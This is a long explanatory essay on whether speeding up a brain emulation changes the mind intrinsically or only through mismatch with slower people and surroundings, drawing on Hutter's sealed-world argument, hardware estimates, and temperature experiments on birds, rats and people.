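# Whether running a mind faster changes the mind or only its relation to the world

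## What it means to run a mind faster, and how to tell what the speed has changed

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has built one yet. Neuroscientists treat it as a distant engineering goal, and philosophers, economists and novelists have long used it as a thought experiment, partly because an emulated person could think at a different speed from everyone else. An emulation's speed would depend on its computer rather than on living neurons, so a fast enough machine could give it a year of thought in an afternoon.

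Writers who imagine such fast minds usually expect trouble. Friends seem to stand still, all news is stale, and the person eventually grows isolated or strange. These predictions tend to confuse the effects of fast thinking in itself with those of being out of step with slower people and things, and of having lived for a very long time. We can largely separate these effects by asking whether the change would remain if everyone else sped up too.

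### What an emulation is

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the standard description of how a brain would be emulated. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. They could do this without understanding how the brain produces intelligence, as long as they had a full inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment.

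Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causal steps of the original, and call a model that only matches the outward results a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

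Brain emulation has reached about the level of the fly. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 model of the adult fruit-fly brain, with over 127,400 neurons, that got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the Russian-language outlet Holod reported in *Ученый назвал возможным перенос человеческого сознания в симуляцию* that the company Eon Systems had connected a fly-brain model to a simulated body, which walked, flew, cleaned its legs and found food. The largest piece of human brain reconstructed down to its synapses, the contact points between neurons, is about a cubic millimetre. Max Schons, who worked on the 2025 report, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades, though not the next few years. Computing power may be the lesser obstacle. Ruohan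 Zhang of the University of Warwick, who led a review covered in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, argues that scientists cannot yet observe a living human brain closely or often enough to know what to put into the model.

Asking what speed does to an emulated mind assumes that the emulation has a mind, and the cases that follow grant that assumption. Most people who work on the question think it is possible. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that a computer system could in principle have experiences, and the group rated brain simulations as the most likely kind to have them. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably leans towards people who already take the idea seriously.

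### Why the same program can run at different speeds

Sandberg and Bostrom write a system's behaviour as a rule for getting from one state to the next:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), with output O(t) = g(x(t)).

Here x(t) is the state of the whole brain at step t, I is the input from the senses, f is the set of rules by which the brain changes, and g turns the brain's state into behaviour. In current models of brain tissue, a step typically represents a tenth of a millisecond of biological time, but f turns a given state and input into the same next state whether the computation takes a microsecond or an hour. An operator speeds up the emulation by running more steps per second, without changing f. Clock time can affect the emulation only through I, if the senses are connected to a world that has not sped up.

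Laboratories have sped up a simulation of a small piece of cortex. In 2014 Potjans and Diesmann published a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of brain surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, and it became a standard test for hardware. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects the results. In 2018 a machine called SpiNNaker ran the model twenty times slower than living tissue. A year later the same type of machine matched the tissue's speed, and in 2023 a cluster of 35 programmable chips ran the model twenty times faster than tissue. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) raised the record to 22.7 times. The fastest of these runs was more than 400 times as fast as the slowest, yet by the standard checks the neurons fired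 in the same statistical pattern throughout. On analogue hardware, which uses a separate physical circuit for each neuron, a cut-down version runs 10,000 times faster than tissue.

This is decent evidence that speed is a property of the machine and can change without changing the network's rules, but it is weak evidence about anything as subtle as a personality. Senk and colleagues note that one of the standard checks gives the same answer even when a programmer replaces individual connection strengths with their average, so it could miss much of what makes one brain differ from another.

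### Subjective time, clock time and k

Any talk of fast minds needs two clocks. Clock time is what ordinary clocks in the physical world measure. Subjective time is time counted by the mind's own processes: if a step stands for a tenth of a millisecond, ten thousand steps make one subjective second, however long the computer takes over them. The speedup factor, k, is the number of subjective seconds that pass in one clock second:

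subjective time = k × clock time.

A living brain has k = 1. An emulation at k = 0.5 runs at half speed, and one at k = 0 is paused. Neuroscientists usually quote the inverse, the "real-time factor", so Schöfmann and colleagues report their record as 0.044.

| Clock time | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 42 days | 114 years |
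| 1 day | 10 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 19 years | 19,000 years |

An emulation at k = 1,000 lives a subjective year in a little under nine clock hours and an eighty-year life in 29 days. At k = 1,000,000, the same life takes 42 minutes.

### How fast an emulation might run

Estimates of the feasible speed differ by a factor of about 200,000.

The economist Robin Hanson argues for the high end in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, his book on a society of emulations. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, between one million and 300 million times faster. A real neuron seems to need at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about one and a half trillionths of a second, some ten billion times faster. If a program could compute within 10,000 switching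 cycles whether a neuron fires, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. Because quite complex parallel programs fit into 10,000 cycles, Hanson concludes that speedups of at least a million seem feasible, provided that energy and cooling are cheap enough. He also expects cost to rise nearly in proportion to speed over a wide range, because the work of a brain divides well among many processors. If he is right, a subjective year costs about as much at k = 1,000 as at k = 1 but finishes sooner.

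The low estimate, about k = 5, comes from a 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, which assumes the chips that data centres already use. The machine must store the state of each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. This takes several petabytes of memory, or between 10,000 and 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. On the central figure of 20,000, each processor simulates about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to compute one step of a tenth of a millisecond. At k = 5 the machine has 20 microseconds for each step, which leaves time for the processors to exchange signals. At k = 10 it has 10 microseconds, less than the arithmetic alone requires. Beyond k = 100 it has less than a microsecond, which is about how long one message takes to make a round trip across the network, so extra processors would not help. Running the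 machine would cost roughly $40,000 per clock hour, or $8,000 per subjective hour at k = 5.

That estimate has weaknesses. djbinder wrote the post with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and says the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations, are less polished and mostly the model's work. The figures depend on a particular model of the neuron and on efficiency gains that nobody has demonstrated at this scale. They could easily be too generous, given that a 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, ran about 120 times slower than real time on 14,000 graphics processors. Still, Zanichelli and colleagues also name memory and the links between chips, ahead of raw processing power, as the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain.

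Much of the gap between Hanson's and djbinder's estimates comes from the different machines they have in mind. Hanson's ratio of signal speeds holds for an emulated brain as compact as a biological one. If the hardware is spread across a hall 150 metres long, about a thousand times the length of a brain, signals have a thousand times as far to travel, which cuts his range to between 1,000 and 300,000. Delays in real network equipment lower it much further. A speed of k = 1,000, at which a mind would go through nineteen years of thought in a week, is therefore out of reach for today's data centres but modest by Hanson's standards. The arguments about what speed does to a mind mostly do not depend on the exact figure, though at k = 5 many of the predicted troubles would be mild, and a friend would seem slow rather than frozen.

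### Telling the effects apart

Suppose an even-tempered woman's emulation runs at k = 1,000 for one clock week, while her friends and surroundings continue at their usual pace. By the end of the week she has become irritable.

Running fast may change a mind directly. This would be an intrinsic effect, one that remains even when everything around her is equally fast and the number of subjective years is held equal. Or she may be sick of waiting. A friend who takes ten clock seconds to reply makes her wait nearly three hours, and irritation at that is a relational effect, because it comes from the mismatch in speed between her and other people or things. Nineteen years have also passed by her own count, and people change in nineteen years. Such a change is a duration effect, and it would happen at whatever speed she lived those years.

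Watching her for that one week cannot settle which it is. Five comparisons can, at least in principle.

| Comparison | Her speed | Companions' speed | Speed of surroundings | Subjective time lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 week |
| Lone speedup | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 19 years |
| Shared speedup | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 19 years |
| Uniform speedup | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 19 years |
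| Same years at ordinary speed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 19 years |

In shared speedup, her friends speed up with her but the physical world does not, roughly as in Hanson's society of emulations. Uniform speedup needs a virtual environment, because nobody can speed up the physical world to match.

Suppose a psychologist scores her irritability out of ten (the numbers are invented). She scores 2 in ordinary life and 8 in lone speedup, a difference of six points. After nineteen years at ordinary speed she scores 4, so two of the six points are a duration effect. She also scores 4 under uniform speedup. She has lived the same number of years in both cases, in surroundings that match her own pace, so the intrinsic effect is zero. If she had scored 5 under uniform speedup, the extra point would have been intrinsic. The remaining four points, from 4 under uniform speedup to 8 under lone speedup, are relational.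 If she scores 5 under shared speedup, three of those four points are due to slow companions and one to a slow physical world.

Most predictions about fast minds compare a person who is sped up alone with one living an ordinary life. That comparison changes her speed, how well her pace matches the world's, and the length of her life all at once.

Real effects would not add up so neatly. Nineteen years of waiting for friends to finish their sentences may make a person far more than nineteen times as bitter as one year would. The bitterness still counts as relational, however long it took to build up, because it would never have started if her friends and surroundings had kept pace with her.

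All five comparisons must use the emulation, even the two at ordinary speed, where it would be natural to use the original woman, because copies can be faulty. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that slightly wrong rules for how synapses change could alter a person's learning, emotional control and personality, as long-term drug use does. An emulation with that fault would be irritable even at k = 1, but anyone who compared the fast emulation with the original woman would blame the speed. The post also considers deleting the weakest 50 to 90% of synapses to save memory. If an operator did that only to the fast version, the comparison would measure the effect of the deletions. The emulation must also be able to learn. Most current models freeze the connections between neurons, and an emulation built that way could not remember nineteen years of waiting or be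 changed by them.

With those precautions, the case for an intrinsic effect depends entirely on comparing a uniform speedup with the same years lived at ordinary speed. According to a well-known argument, nobody living through one could tell it from the other.

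## A whole virtual world sped up at once

The argument comes from *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had argued that machines able to design better machines could set off runaway growth in intelligence. Hutter wondered whether anybody would notice this growth. He imagined a virtual world, similar to Second Life, populated by emulated people, and asked what they would experience as their computers got faster.

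The owners of the computers could use extra computing power to add inhabitants to a virtual world, each no faster than before, or to run the whole world faster, people and surroundings alike. Hutter thinks the inhabitants could not recognise such a speedup from inside, because their clocks, sunsets and neighbours would speed up along with their thoughts. They could detect it only by observing the physical world, which would seem to slow down.

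Hutter considers an extreme case in which each subjective year takes half as much clock time as the one before, starting at six months. The clock times add up to a single year, in which the inhabitants live through infinitely many. He compares this to the reverse of falling into a black hole, where the astronaut reaches the centre in a finite time by their own watch, while a distant observer sees them slow down and never quite vanish. Hutter doubts that physics allows the infinite version. In any finite stretch of it, though, life inside would go on as usual while the outside world appeared to slow towards a halt.

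### The argument in mathematics

The step-by-step rule for an emulation has a continuous version, which is easier to speed up on paper:

dx/dt = f(x, u).

As before, x is the state of the mind and f is the rule by which it changes, but f now gives the rate of change, dx/dt, instead of the next state. The input from the senses is now written u.

Now an operator runs the mind k times as fast. At clock time t the fast version, y, should be in the state that the original reached at time kt, so y(t) = x(kt). With k = 10, y is after three seconds where x was after thirty. The chain rule of calculus then gives

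dy/dt = k f(y, u(kt)).

The k in front of f means that every change happens k times as fast, which better hardware can provide. The kt inside u separately requires the input to arrive k times as fast. If k is 10, a sentence that took ten seconds to hear must now take one. If the input keeps its old pace, the equation becomes dy/dt = k f(y, u(t)). x(kt) generally doesn't solve this equation, so the fast mind goes through different states from the slow one.

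In Hutter's sealed world, the requirement on inputs is met automatically. Let X be the state of the entire world, including every person and object. Nothing lies outside X to provide an input, so dX/dt = F(X), where F is the rule for the whole world. The fast version Y(t) = X(kt) follows dY/dt = k F(Y). Each person's input comes from other parts of the world, which have sped up by the same factor k.

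Noticing something is also a change of state. If an inhabitant of the fast world thought "everything has got quicker", that thought would be part of Y, so the same person would have the same thought at the matching moment in the slow world, where it would be false. The inhabitants therefore can't tell from anything they observe which world they are in. So the irritable woman should score the same under uniform speedup as after nineteen years at ordinary speed. If the assumptions hold, the intrinsic effect on anything she thinks, says or does is zero.

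*Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2018) derives the same equation for recurrent neural networks, programs that carry a running memory of their input. It also lets the speed vary, by replacing kt with any function c(t) that always increases, and k with dc/dt, the speed at that moment. An operator could run the sealed world at k = 1,000 in the morning and k = 2 in the afternoon, and nobody inside would notice the switch.

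### Two people exchanging messages

Ada and Ben live in the virtual world and write to each other. Each takes ten seconds to read a message and answer it, and the virtual post takes two seconds each way, so Ada waits fourteen seconds for a reply. Let x be the share of her attention still on the conversation. It is 1 when she sends a message and falls according to dx/dt = −x/20 until Ben's answer restores it. After fourteen seconds, x is e^(−14/20), or about 0.50.

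| What runs at k = 10 | Post, each way | Ben's answering time | Ada's wait by the clock | Ada's wait in subjective time | Attention left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 s | 10 s | 14 s | 14 s | 0.50 |
| Ada, Ben and the post | 0.2 s | 1 s | 1.4 s | 14 s | 0.50 |
| Ada and Ben | 2 s | 1 s | 5 s | 50 s | 0.08 |
| Ada | 2 s | 10 s | 14 s | 140 s | 0.001 |

When everything speeds up, Ada's attention falls ten times as fast (dy/dt = −10y/20), but the reply arrives in a tenth of the time, so her attention is again at 0.50 when it comes. When only Ada speeds up, she has practically forgotten the conversation by the time Ben answers. When everything except the post speeds up, her subjective wait more than triples, even though she and Ben are equally fast.

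Ben's words could be the same in every row and arrive in the same order, with only the silences between them differing. A program that only waited for the next message would give the same answers however slowly the messages came. But people check, find no reply, and start to wonder what they did wrong, so for them the silence is an input too.

### The same test on a real computer

In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Gupta, Yocum and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with an operating system in Ada's place. They wanted to see how ordinary software would behave on networks faster than any they could buy, so they slowed the operating system's timekeeping. If the system counts one second for every ten that pass, data arriving at one gigabit per second appears to arrive at ten.

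To check the method, the researchers recorded traffic on a link that carried 100 megabits per second with a delay of 10 milliseconds. They then slowed the computer's clock tenfold, cut the link to 10 megabits per second and stretched the delay to 100 milliseconds. They also tried a hundredfold slowdown, with one megabit per second and a delay of one second. By the computer's own clock, the average gap between outgoing packets stayed nearly the same: 0.458 milliseconds at normal speed, 0.451 at a tenfold slowdown and 0.448 at a hundredfold one. It did so because they had rescaled the network as well as the clock. If they had left the delay at 10 milliseconds, the slowed system would have measured a shorter round trip, and that measurement helps determine when it resends lost data.

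Scaling every part was fiddly. Linux used up to five sources of time, and on the test hardware a program could still read the processor's cycle counter and discover the true rate. Some processing also happened outside the slowed part of the machine. This caused little error, because an unscaled delay is shorter in a slowed system's time and at worst shrinks to nothing. For a fast mind, the delay would be longer in subjective time. An overlooked delay of one millisecond lasts a subjective second at k = 1,000 and about seventeen minutes at k = 1,000,000, so a nearly uniform speedup becomes less uniform as k grows.

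### Speeding up only the person, or only the world

Hutter also considers changing the speed of an agent, his term for anything that observes and acts, relative to its environment. To the agent, being sped up k times is equivalent to having the environment slowed k times, because the two situations differ only by a uniform speedup of both. The woman at k = 1,000 is in the same position as an ordinary person whose whole world runs at a thousandth of its usual speed. A worker held up by slow colleagues would similarly experience the same gain from slowing down as from having the colleagues speed up.

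His summary, slightly rearranged, depends on whose time one uses to measure performance.

| Change | Per unit of the agent's own time | Per unit of the environment's time |
|---|---|---|
| Faster agent, or slower environment | Better reasoned but less informed decisions | More intelligent decisions |
| Slower agent, or faster environment | Better informed but less reasoned decisions | Less intelligent decisions |

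By ordinary clocks the two speeds do separate jobs: a faster agent reasons more, and a faster environment supplies more information.

A fast thinker is less informed in one column and simply more intelligent in the other because the effect of her speed depends on how often she has to make decisions. Suppose she gets news once every clock hour. At k = 1,000, she has about 42 subjective days to think about each bulletin. If she only has to act when a bulletin arrives, she loses nothing, and she has thought about the news for far longer than everyone else. But if she has to make a decision every subjective day, she makes 41 out of every 42 without fresh news. In both cases she has heard as much as everyone else, and she is short of information only relative to how much she thinks.

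Hutter expects her to become more reflective and, on the whole, to decide better. He also suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can do with incomplete information, which seems right. Perfect play in noughts and crosses is easy, and another month of thought would not improve it. Someone who wants to know whether a friend is angry may need to hear the friend speak, and thinking about it for 42 days could well make the guess worse. Hutter's table is about the quality of decisions, so a reader could accept all of it and still expect the fast person to be miserable.

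An unaccelerated observer of a fast virtual world receives far more information than they can process. Hutter expects outsiders to record events and replay them in slow motion, falling ever further behind. At a speedup of k = 1,000, one clock day of recordings takes 2.7 years to watch. Eventually, he thinks, outsiders could monitor only coarse statistics, and intelligent interaction with the inhabitants would become impossible. In *Hutter on Singularity* (2012), Robin Hanson is sceptical that it would become impossible. He argues that foragers found farming societies harder to understand as those societies changed faster, and farmers had the same trouble with industrial cities, but neither group reached a sharp point at which understanding stopped.

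### What the argument takes for granted

A uniform speedup requires every process to scale equally. In a virtual world this is easier than it sounds, because the computer can finish working out the next state of everything before it lets anything move on. If a crowded street takes longer to compute than an empty field, the whole world waits for the street. The world's speed then becomes jerky by outside clocks, but as with any change in the speed of a sealed world, nobody inside can tell. (Living neurons are a harder case, since nobody can simply instruct their chemistry to keep in step.)

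An operator could still spoil this by taking longer steps instead of running more of them per second. With one-second steps, Ada's attention after fourteen seconds comes out at 0.49, close to the exact answer of 0.50. With a single fourteen-second step, it comes out at 0.30. Tallec and Ollivier similarly warn that a model that works in steps cannot handle events that happen too fast for it. A mind accelerated this way might well behave strangely, but the cause would be the coarse arithmetic rather than the speed.

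Hutter's claim also requires that nobody consults an outside clock. The online game *EVE Online* shows how hard this is to arrange. Space battles with thousands of players can overload its server, so CCP Veritas (2011), a developer of the game, proposed in *Introducing Time Dilation (TiDi)* to slow the game's clock until the server could keep up. Physics, weapons and the recharging of shields would all slow down. The timers that set when a besieged structure becomes vulnerable again would keep running at normal speed, because otherwise players could delay that moment by crowding into the area. CCP Veritas suggested as a rule of thumb that if players would look at their watches to see when something will finish, it probably should not slow down.

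According to the players' wiki EVE University, the finished system can slow a battle to a tenth of normal speed while timers for manufacturing, skill training and structure repair continue at the usual rate. So a pilot who lived inside the game could work out the slowdown by comparing a missile's flight with a training timer.

Chalmers raises this kind of objection to Hutter. In *The Singularity*, his reply to his commentators, he accepts that a uniform speedup might be undetectable from within, but he expects real virtual worlds to contain some unaccelerated process that the inhabitants can compare themselves with. He is probably right. Two messages from outside, stamped 3.6 seconds apart but received an hour apart by an inhabitant's own clock, would be enough for the inhabitant to work out that k = 1,000. This limits how often Hutter's case would occur, but it doesn't refute what he says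 about it. The inhabitant has detected a mismatch with the outside, and any distress it causes is a relational effect.

Chalmers adds that improving the inhabitants' algorithms would probably show up as differences in kind. That also seems right, but changing an algorithm changes f, so an operator who does it is doing more than speeding up the mind.

The argument also treats a mind as determined by its sequence of states. If the emulation includes random events, two runs will diverge even at the same speed, so the claim has to be that they go through the same states with the same probabilities. The more serious difficulty is that no equation of this kind can settle whether the same sequence of states guarantees the same experience, even though the derivation covers everything the inhabitants say, do and remember, including what they say about how fast time seems to pass.

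### Why a working civilisation cannot stay sealed

A sealed world is of little use to anyone outside it. In *The Temporal Singularity*, Spigler (2018) imagines societies of artificial minds that live in a fast simulation and do science for the slower world that built it. Programmers already do something similar on a small scale when they train software to play video games, speeding up the game along with the player. A program learning an Atari game on a desktop computer can process thousands of frames per second, while a human player sees between 15 and 60.

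Spigler expects that the inhabitants will always need the physical world to get experimental data, to maintain and upgrade their computers, and to manufacture whatever they invent. None of these speeds up with the simulation. Suppose a research project takes 1,000 days of thought and ten days in a physical laboratory. At k = 1 it takes 1,010 days. At k = 1,000 the thinking takes one clock day and the laboratory work still takes ten, so the project finishes about 92 times faster. The scientists in the simulation would experience less than three years of thinking and a 27-year wait for the laboratory result. Even an infinitely fast simulation would finish the project only 101 times faster.

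Manufacturing delays are worse. If a factory needs three clock months to build the inhabitants' next computer, they wait 250 subjective years for it. Maintenance could put parts of the world out of sync with each other. If an engineer took an hour to replace the processors running one district, the people there would be frozen while their neighbours lived through 42 days.

Spigler proposes alternating between fast work inside the virtual world and testing outside it. He also suggests that the inhabitants could plan the outside work in detail and divide it among many people. Mathematics and philosophy, he notes, need the physical world less often than engineering does. He concedes that dependence on the physical world may still limit the speedup. It might even keep such civilisations at home, because space travel is already slow and he thinks it would become unbearable at their speed.

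However, the inhabitants don't have to experience these waits in full. An operator could pause the whole simulation while the laboratory worked, and the results would seem to come back at once. Or the operator could drop to k = 1, and the scientists would wait an ordinary ten days. Either way, the project takes as long in outside time as before, but nobody inside ages much while waiting. This works as long as contact with the physical world comes in batches. Someone who sees and hears that world continuously has no waits between batches, and only k = 1 matches the speed of their input.

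## A fast brain with ordinary senses: the 2012 dispute and experiments on neurons

Nobody in Hutter's sealed world notices a speedup, because everything speeds up together. In July 2012 the biologist PZ Myers considered an emulated brain without such a world and concluded that the idea of running it faster was confused. He was answering the blogger Chris Hallquist, who had explained how scanning and software might copy a brain and had recommended the report by Sandberg and Bostrom. Most of Myers's reply was about scanning. He had prepared zebrafish brains for the electron microscope, and doubted that anybody could preserve a whole human brain well enough to copy it. But he also attacked a passage about speed, which pointed out that nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second at most, whereas software can move to faster hardware.

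Myers had two complaints, which he and his critics often treated as one. The first was about timing inside the brain. Nerve fibres differ in how they carry signals, synapses weaken with repeated use, and some strengthen only when one cell fires just before another. Some neurons respond to a tiny lag between two incoming signals. Myers thought nobody could speed all of this up with a single adjustment. The second complaint, about the senses, came out in the argument that followed. He wrote that unless the programmers also built a sped-up model of the whole universe, they would have a brain running very fast in a sensory deprivation tank, and it would go insane.

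### Whether a brain has a dial

In answer to the complaint about timing, a commenter called Andrew G. wrote that the delays between neurons are part of the simulation, so they speed up with everything else in it. Programmers find it harder to hold a simulation to real time than to let it run as fast as the computer allows.

An example shows why he was right. Suppose neuron C fires only if signals from neurons A and B reach it within a millisecond of each other. A's fibre takes 5 milliseconds to carry a signal and B's takes 3, so A has to fire about 2 milliseconds before B. In an emulation with steps of a tenth of a millisecond, A fires at step 0, B fires at step 20, and both signals arrive at step 50. If the computer runs twice as many steps per second, both signals still arrive at step 50, so C still fires.

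If the cells run at k = 2 but the fibres keep their original speed, B fires one clock millisecond after A. Counting from when A fires, A's signal reaches C at 5 clock milliseconds and B's at 4. That gap is two subjective milliseconds for C, so C does not fire. Myers correctly described what happens to a brain when only part of it speeds up, but he was wrong to think that a faster computer would do this to an emulation.

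Another commenter, Marcus Ranum, defended the objection with the example of a simulated V-8 engine. He argued that a good enough simulation would wreck itself at 10,000 revolutions per minute, because the simulated oil could not keep the bearings lubricated. Others replied that he had changed the engine's speed rather than the simulation's. If a computer simulates an engine turning at 1,000 revolutions per minute and runs the simulation ten times as fast, the engine still turns at 1,000 revolutions per minute in simulated time, and the oil has as much of that time as before to reach the bearings. They compared it to playing a film at double speed. Ranum thought it over and said he had been wrong.

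He had a better example from the early 1980s, when he helped move a Unix operating system to a faster machine. If such a system allows a hard drive a certain number of ticks to get ready, and the ticks now come a hundred times as often, the drive, which has not sped up, will not be ready in time and the system may miss its signal. An emulation could fail in the same way if any part of it still ran on clock time.

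Programmers could easily overlook such a piece. Lifeboat Foundation's *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation (slides)* (2025), from a workshop in Stockholm, points to biological processes beyond the usual electrical activity of neurons that may affect experience, on timescales from milliseconds to years. Suppose a programmer models the daily rise and fall of a sleep hormone by reading the computer's clock. At k = 10, the emulation would become sleepy once every ten subjective days. She would soon be unwell, and fast thinking would appear to be the cause. But the problem would disappear if the hormone sped up too, so it is not an intrinsic effect, even though it arises entirely inside her simulated body.

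### Slowing one part of a songbird's brain

Biologists can crudely speed up or slow down living tissue by warming or cooling it. Temperature doesn't affect every process in a cell equally, and researchers usually warm or cool only one region at a time. Their experiments are therefore a good guide to the uneven speedup that Myers feared, but not to uniform speedup.

The best-known experiment used zebra finches. An adult finch sings a motif lasting half a second to a second, made up of syllables lasting about a tenth of a second, and its timing varies by only about 1% between repetitions. Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, wanted to know which part of the brain controls this timing. They fitted birds with a 0.7-gram device that could cool or warm HVC, a song area near the surface of the brain, in both hemispheres.

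All ten birds sang more slowly when the device cooled HVC, and their motifs lengthened by 16.9% to 44.9%. The change was immediate and lasted for an hour or more. On average, the motif stretched by 2.8% for each degree of cooling, and every level of the song stretched by a similar amount.

| Part of the song | Average lengthening per °C of cooling |
|---|---|
| Fine structure within a syllable | 2.9% |
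| Start of one syllable to start of the next | 3.1% |
| Start of one motif to start of the next | 3.2% |
| Silent gap between syllables | 3.7% |

Cooling did not quite act as a dial for the bird's speed, because it slowed the sequence of sounds in the song but not the vibrations within each sound. The finches' muscles and airways stayed as warm as usual, so their songs kept nearly the same acoustic structure. If the whole bird had slowed down uniformly, an unslowed listener would have heard the song drop in pitch, as a recording does when played 20% slower.

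Long and Fee then cooled RA, the area through which HVC drives the voice and breathing. In anaesthetised birds, ten degrees of cooling cut the spontaneous firing rate of RA's neurons by a factor of about 2.5. In singing birds, it had no detectable effect on the song's timing after the researchers corrected for some cooling of HVC. They suggest that neurons in HVC fire one after another like falling dominoes, and that RA responds to each one almost immediately. Cooling HVC would therefore add a small delay at each step, and these delays would accumulate, whereas any delay from cooling RA would not carry over to the next note. In a computer model with a separate speed for each area, described in *A Hierarchical Neuronal Model for Generation and Online Recognition of Birdsongs*, slowing HVC also slows the song, but slowing RA does not.

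When Long and Fee cooled HVC on only one side of the brain, the song slowed less than when they cooled both sides, and less evenly. Cooling the left side stretched some notes but not others, and cooling the right side often stretched the notes that cooling the left had not. The two sides seem to alternate in controlling the song's timing. The birds still produced recognisable songs with a normal sound, so their brains could tolerate a modest mismatch between the two sides.

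Canary song was less tolerant of cooling. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* reports that in seven males, cooling HVC by up to five degrees stretched the song, but further cooling broke many of the complex syllables into shorter pieces. *A circular model for song motor control in Serinus canaria* offers an explanation. HVC sends signals down to the areas that control breathing and receives signals back from below. Cold lengthens the bursts of activity in HVC and delays the effect of the returning signals. In the model, those two changes are enough to break up the long syllables without any change in the wiring.

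Slowing one area of a bird's brain can leave the song's timing unchanged, slow the song, or break it apart, depending on what the area does and how far its timing shifts from that of the rest of the brain. This is good evidence for Myers's view that the parts of a brain rely on each other's timing. The mismatches in these experiments were small. A motif lengthened by 45% means that the area setting its pace ran at about k = 0.7. If an engineer left one important loop of an emulation at ordinary speed while the rest ran at k = 1,000, it would be surprising if anything like the original person survived.

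### Warm brains and the sense of time

Cooling can also change what an animal judges, and perhaps what it thinks. In *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments*, Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2015) recorded from the striatum, a deep part of the brain that helps to select actions, while rats judged the lengths of intervals. Activity there ran through its usual sequence faster when the rats judged an interval to be long, and slower when they judged it to be short. This might have been a coincidence or a reflection of how the rats were moving, so some of the same researchers tested the link by changing the speed themselves.

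Monteiro, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023), in *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision*, played rats two tones separated by between 0.6 and 2.4 seconds. The rats got water for choosing the "short" port when the gap was under 1.5 seconds and the "long" port when it was over. During the task, a probe in the striatum cooled the tissue at its tip by about three or five degrees, or warmed it by one and a half, in three-minute blocks. All eleven rats chose "short" more often when the striatum was cold. The six rats with a newer device that could also warm the striatum chose "long" more often when it was warm.

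Some invented speeds illustrate the pattern. If the striatum runs at 0.9 of its usual pace, it gets through only 1.44 seconds' worth of activity in a 1.6-second gap, and the rat calls the gap short. If it runs at 1.1 times its usual pace, it gets through 1.54 seconds' worth in a 1.4-second gap, and the rat calls the gap long. The rat makes these mistakes because the timing of the tones hasn't changed, and because it learned what 1.5 seconds feels like with its striatum at ordinary temperature. If the whole rat and the tones had slowed by the same factor, the rat would not have made these mistakes.

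Temperature changed more than the pace of activity in the striatum. In anaesthetised rats, cold stretched the striatum's sequences of activity and warmth compressed them, but both lowered the neurons' resting firing rate. Awake rats also moved slightly more slowly on average whether the probe warmed or cooled the striatum, although warmed rats would be expected to move faster if temperature changed only speed. The rats took much the same paths to the ports in both conditions.

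People show a similar change in their sense of time. In the 1930s the physiologist Hudson Hoagland noticed that his wife, ill with a fever, counted out a minute too quickly. *Frequency matters*, a review that covers his work and later studies, describes this as perhaps the simplest and most reliable finding about how people's time estimates can be shifted in both directions, with shorter estimates at higher temperatures and longer ones at lower temperatures. A fast internal clock can explain both these shorter estimates and the warm rats' choice of "long". A person whose clock runs 10% fast will stop after about 55 seconds when trying to count out a minute, but will think a minute marked out by somebody else lasted 66 seconds.

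van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues (2019), in *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines*, tested whether a fast internal clock also changes decisions. Volunteers learned an interval and then sat up to their necks in a tub of water at 38 °C, or in cooler water on another occasion. They reproduced the interval by pressing a button twice. They also watched two flickering shapes and had to say which flickered faster, within a deadline equal to the interval they had learned. By the end of the hot session they were reproducing the interval as shorter than before, answering the flicker question faster and making more mistakes.

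The researchers fitted a standard model of decision-making, in which a person gathers evidence for each answer until one answer reaches a threshold. Heat lowered the threshold, so people settled for less evidence, but it did not reliably make them gather evidence faster. The shapes flickered at a pace the experimenters had fixed, so even somebody whose whole brain ran 10% faster could not have seen the flickers any sooner. To that person the deadline would have seemed to arrive early, with less to go on, much as Hutter expects a fast thinker to be short of information. The results therefore don't rule out that heat made people think faster.

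The study can't distinguish between the two explanations. Arousal may also have affected the results, since the volunteers' hearts beat faster in the hot water and arousal alone can distort a person's sense of time. The link between the two tasks was also weak. The volunteers who cut the interval shortest made somewhat more mistakes, but they were not the ones whose answers had sped up most. A feverish person's haste is therefore doubtful evidence about how an emulation would feel even at k = 1.1, and living tissue cannot get anywhere near k = 10.

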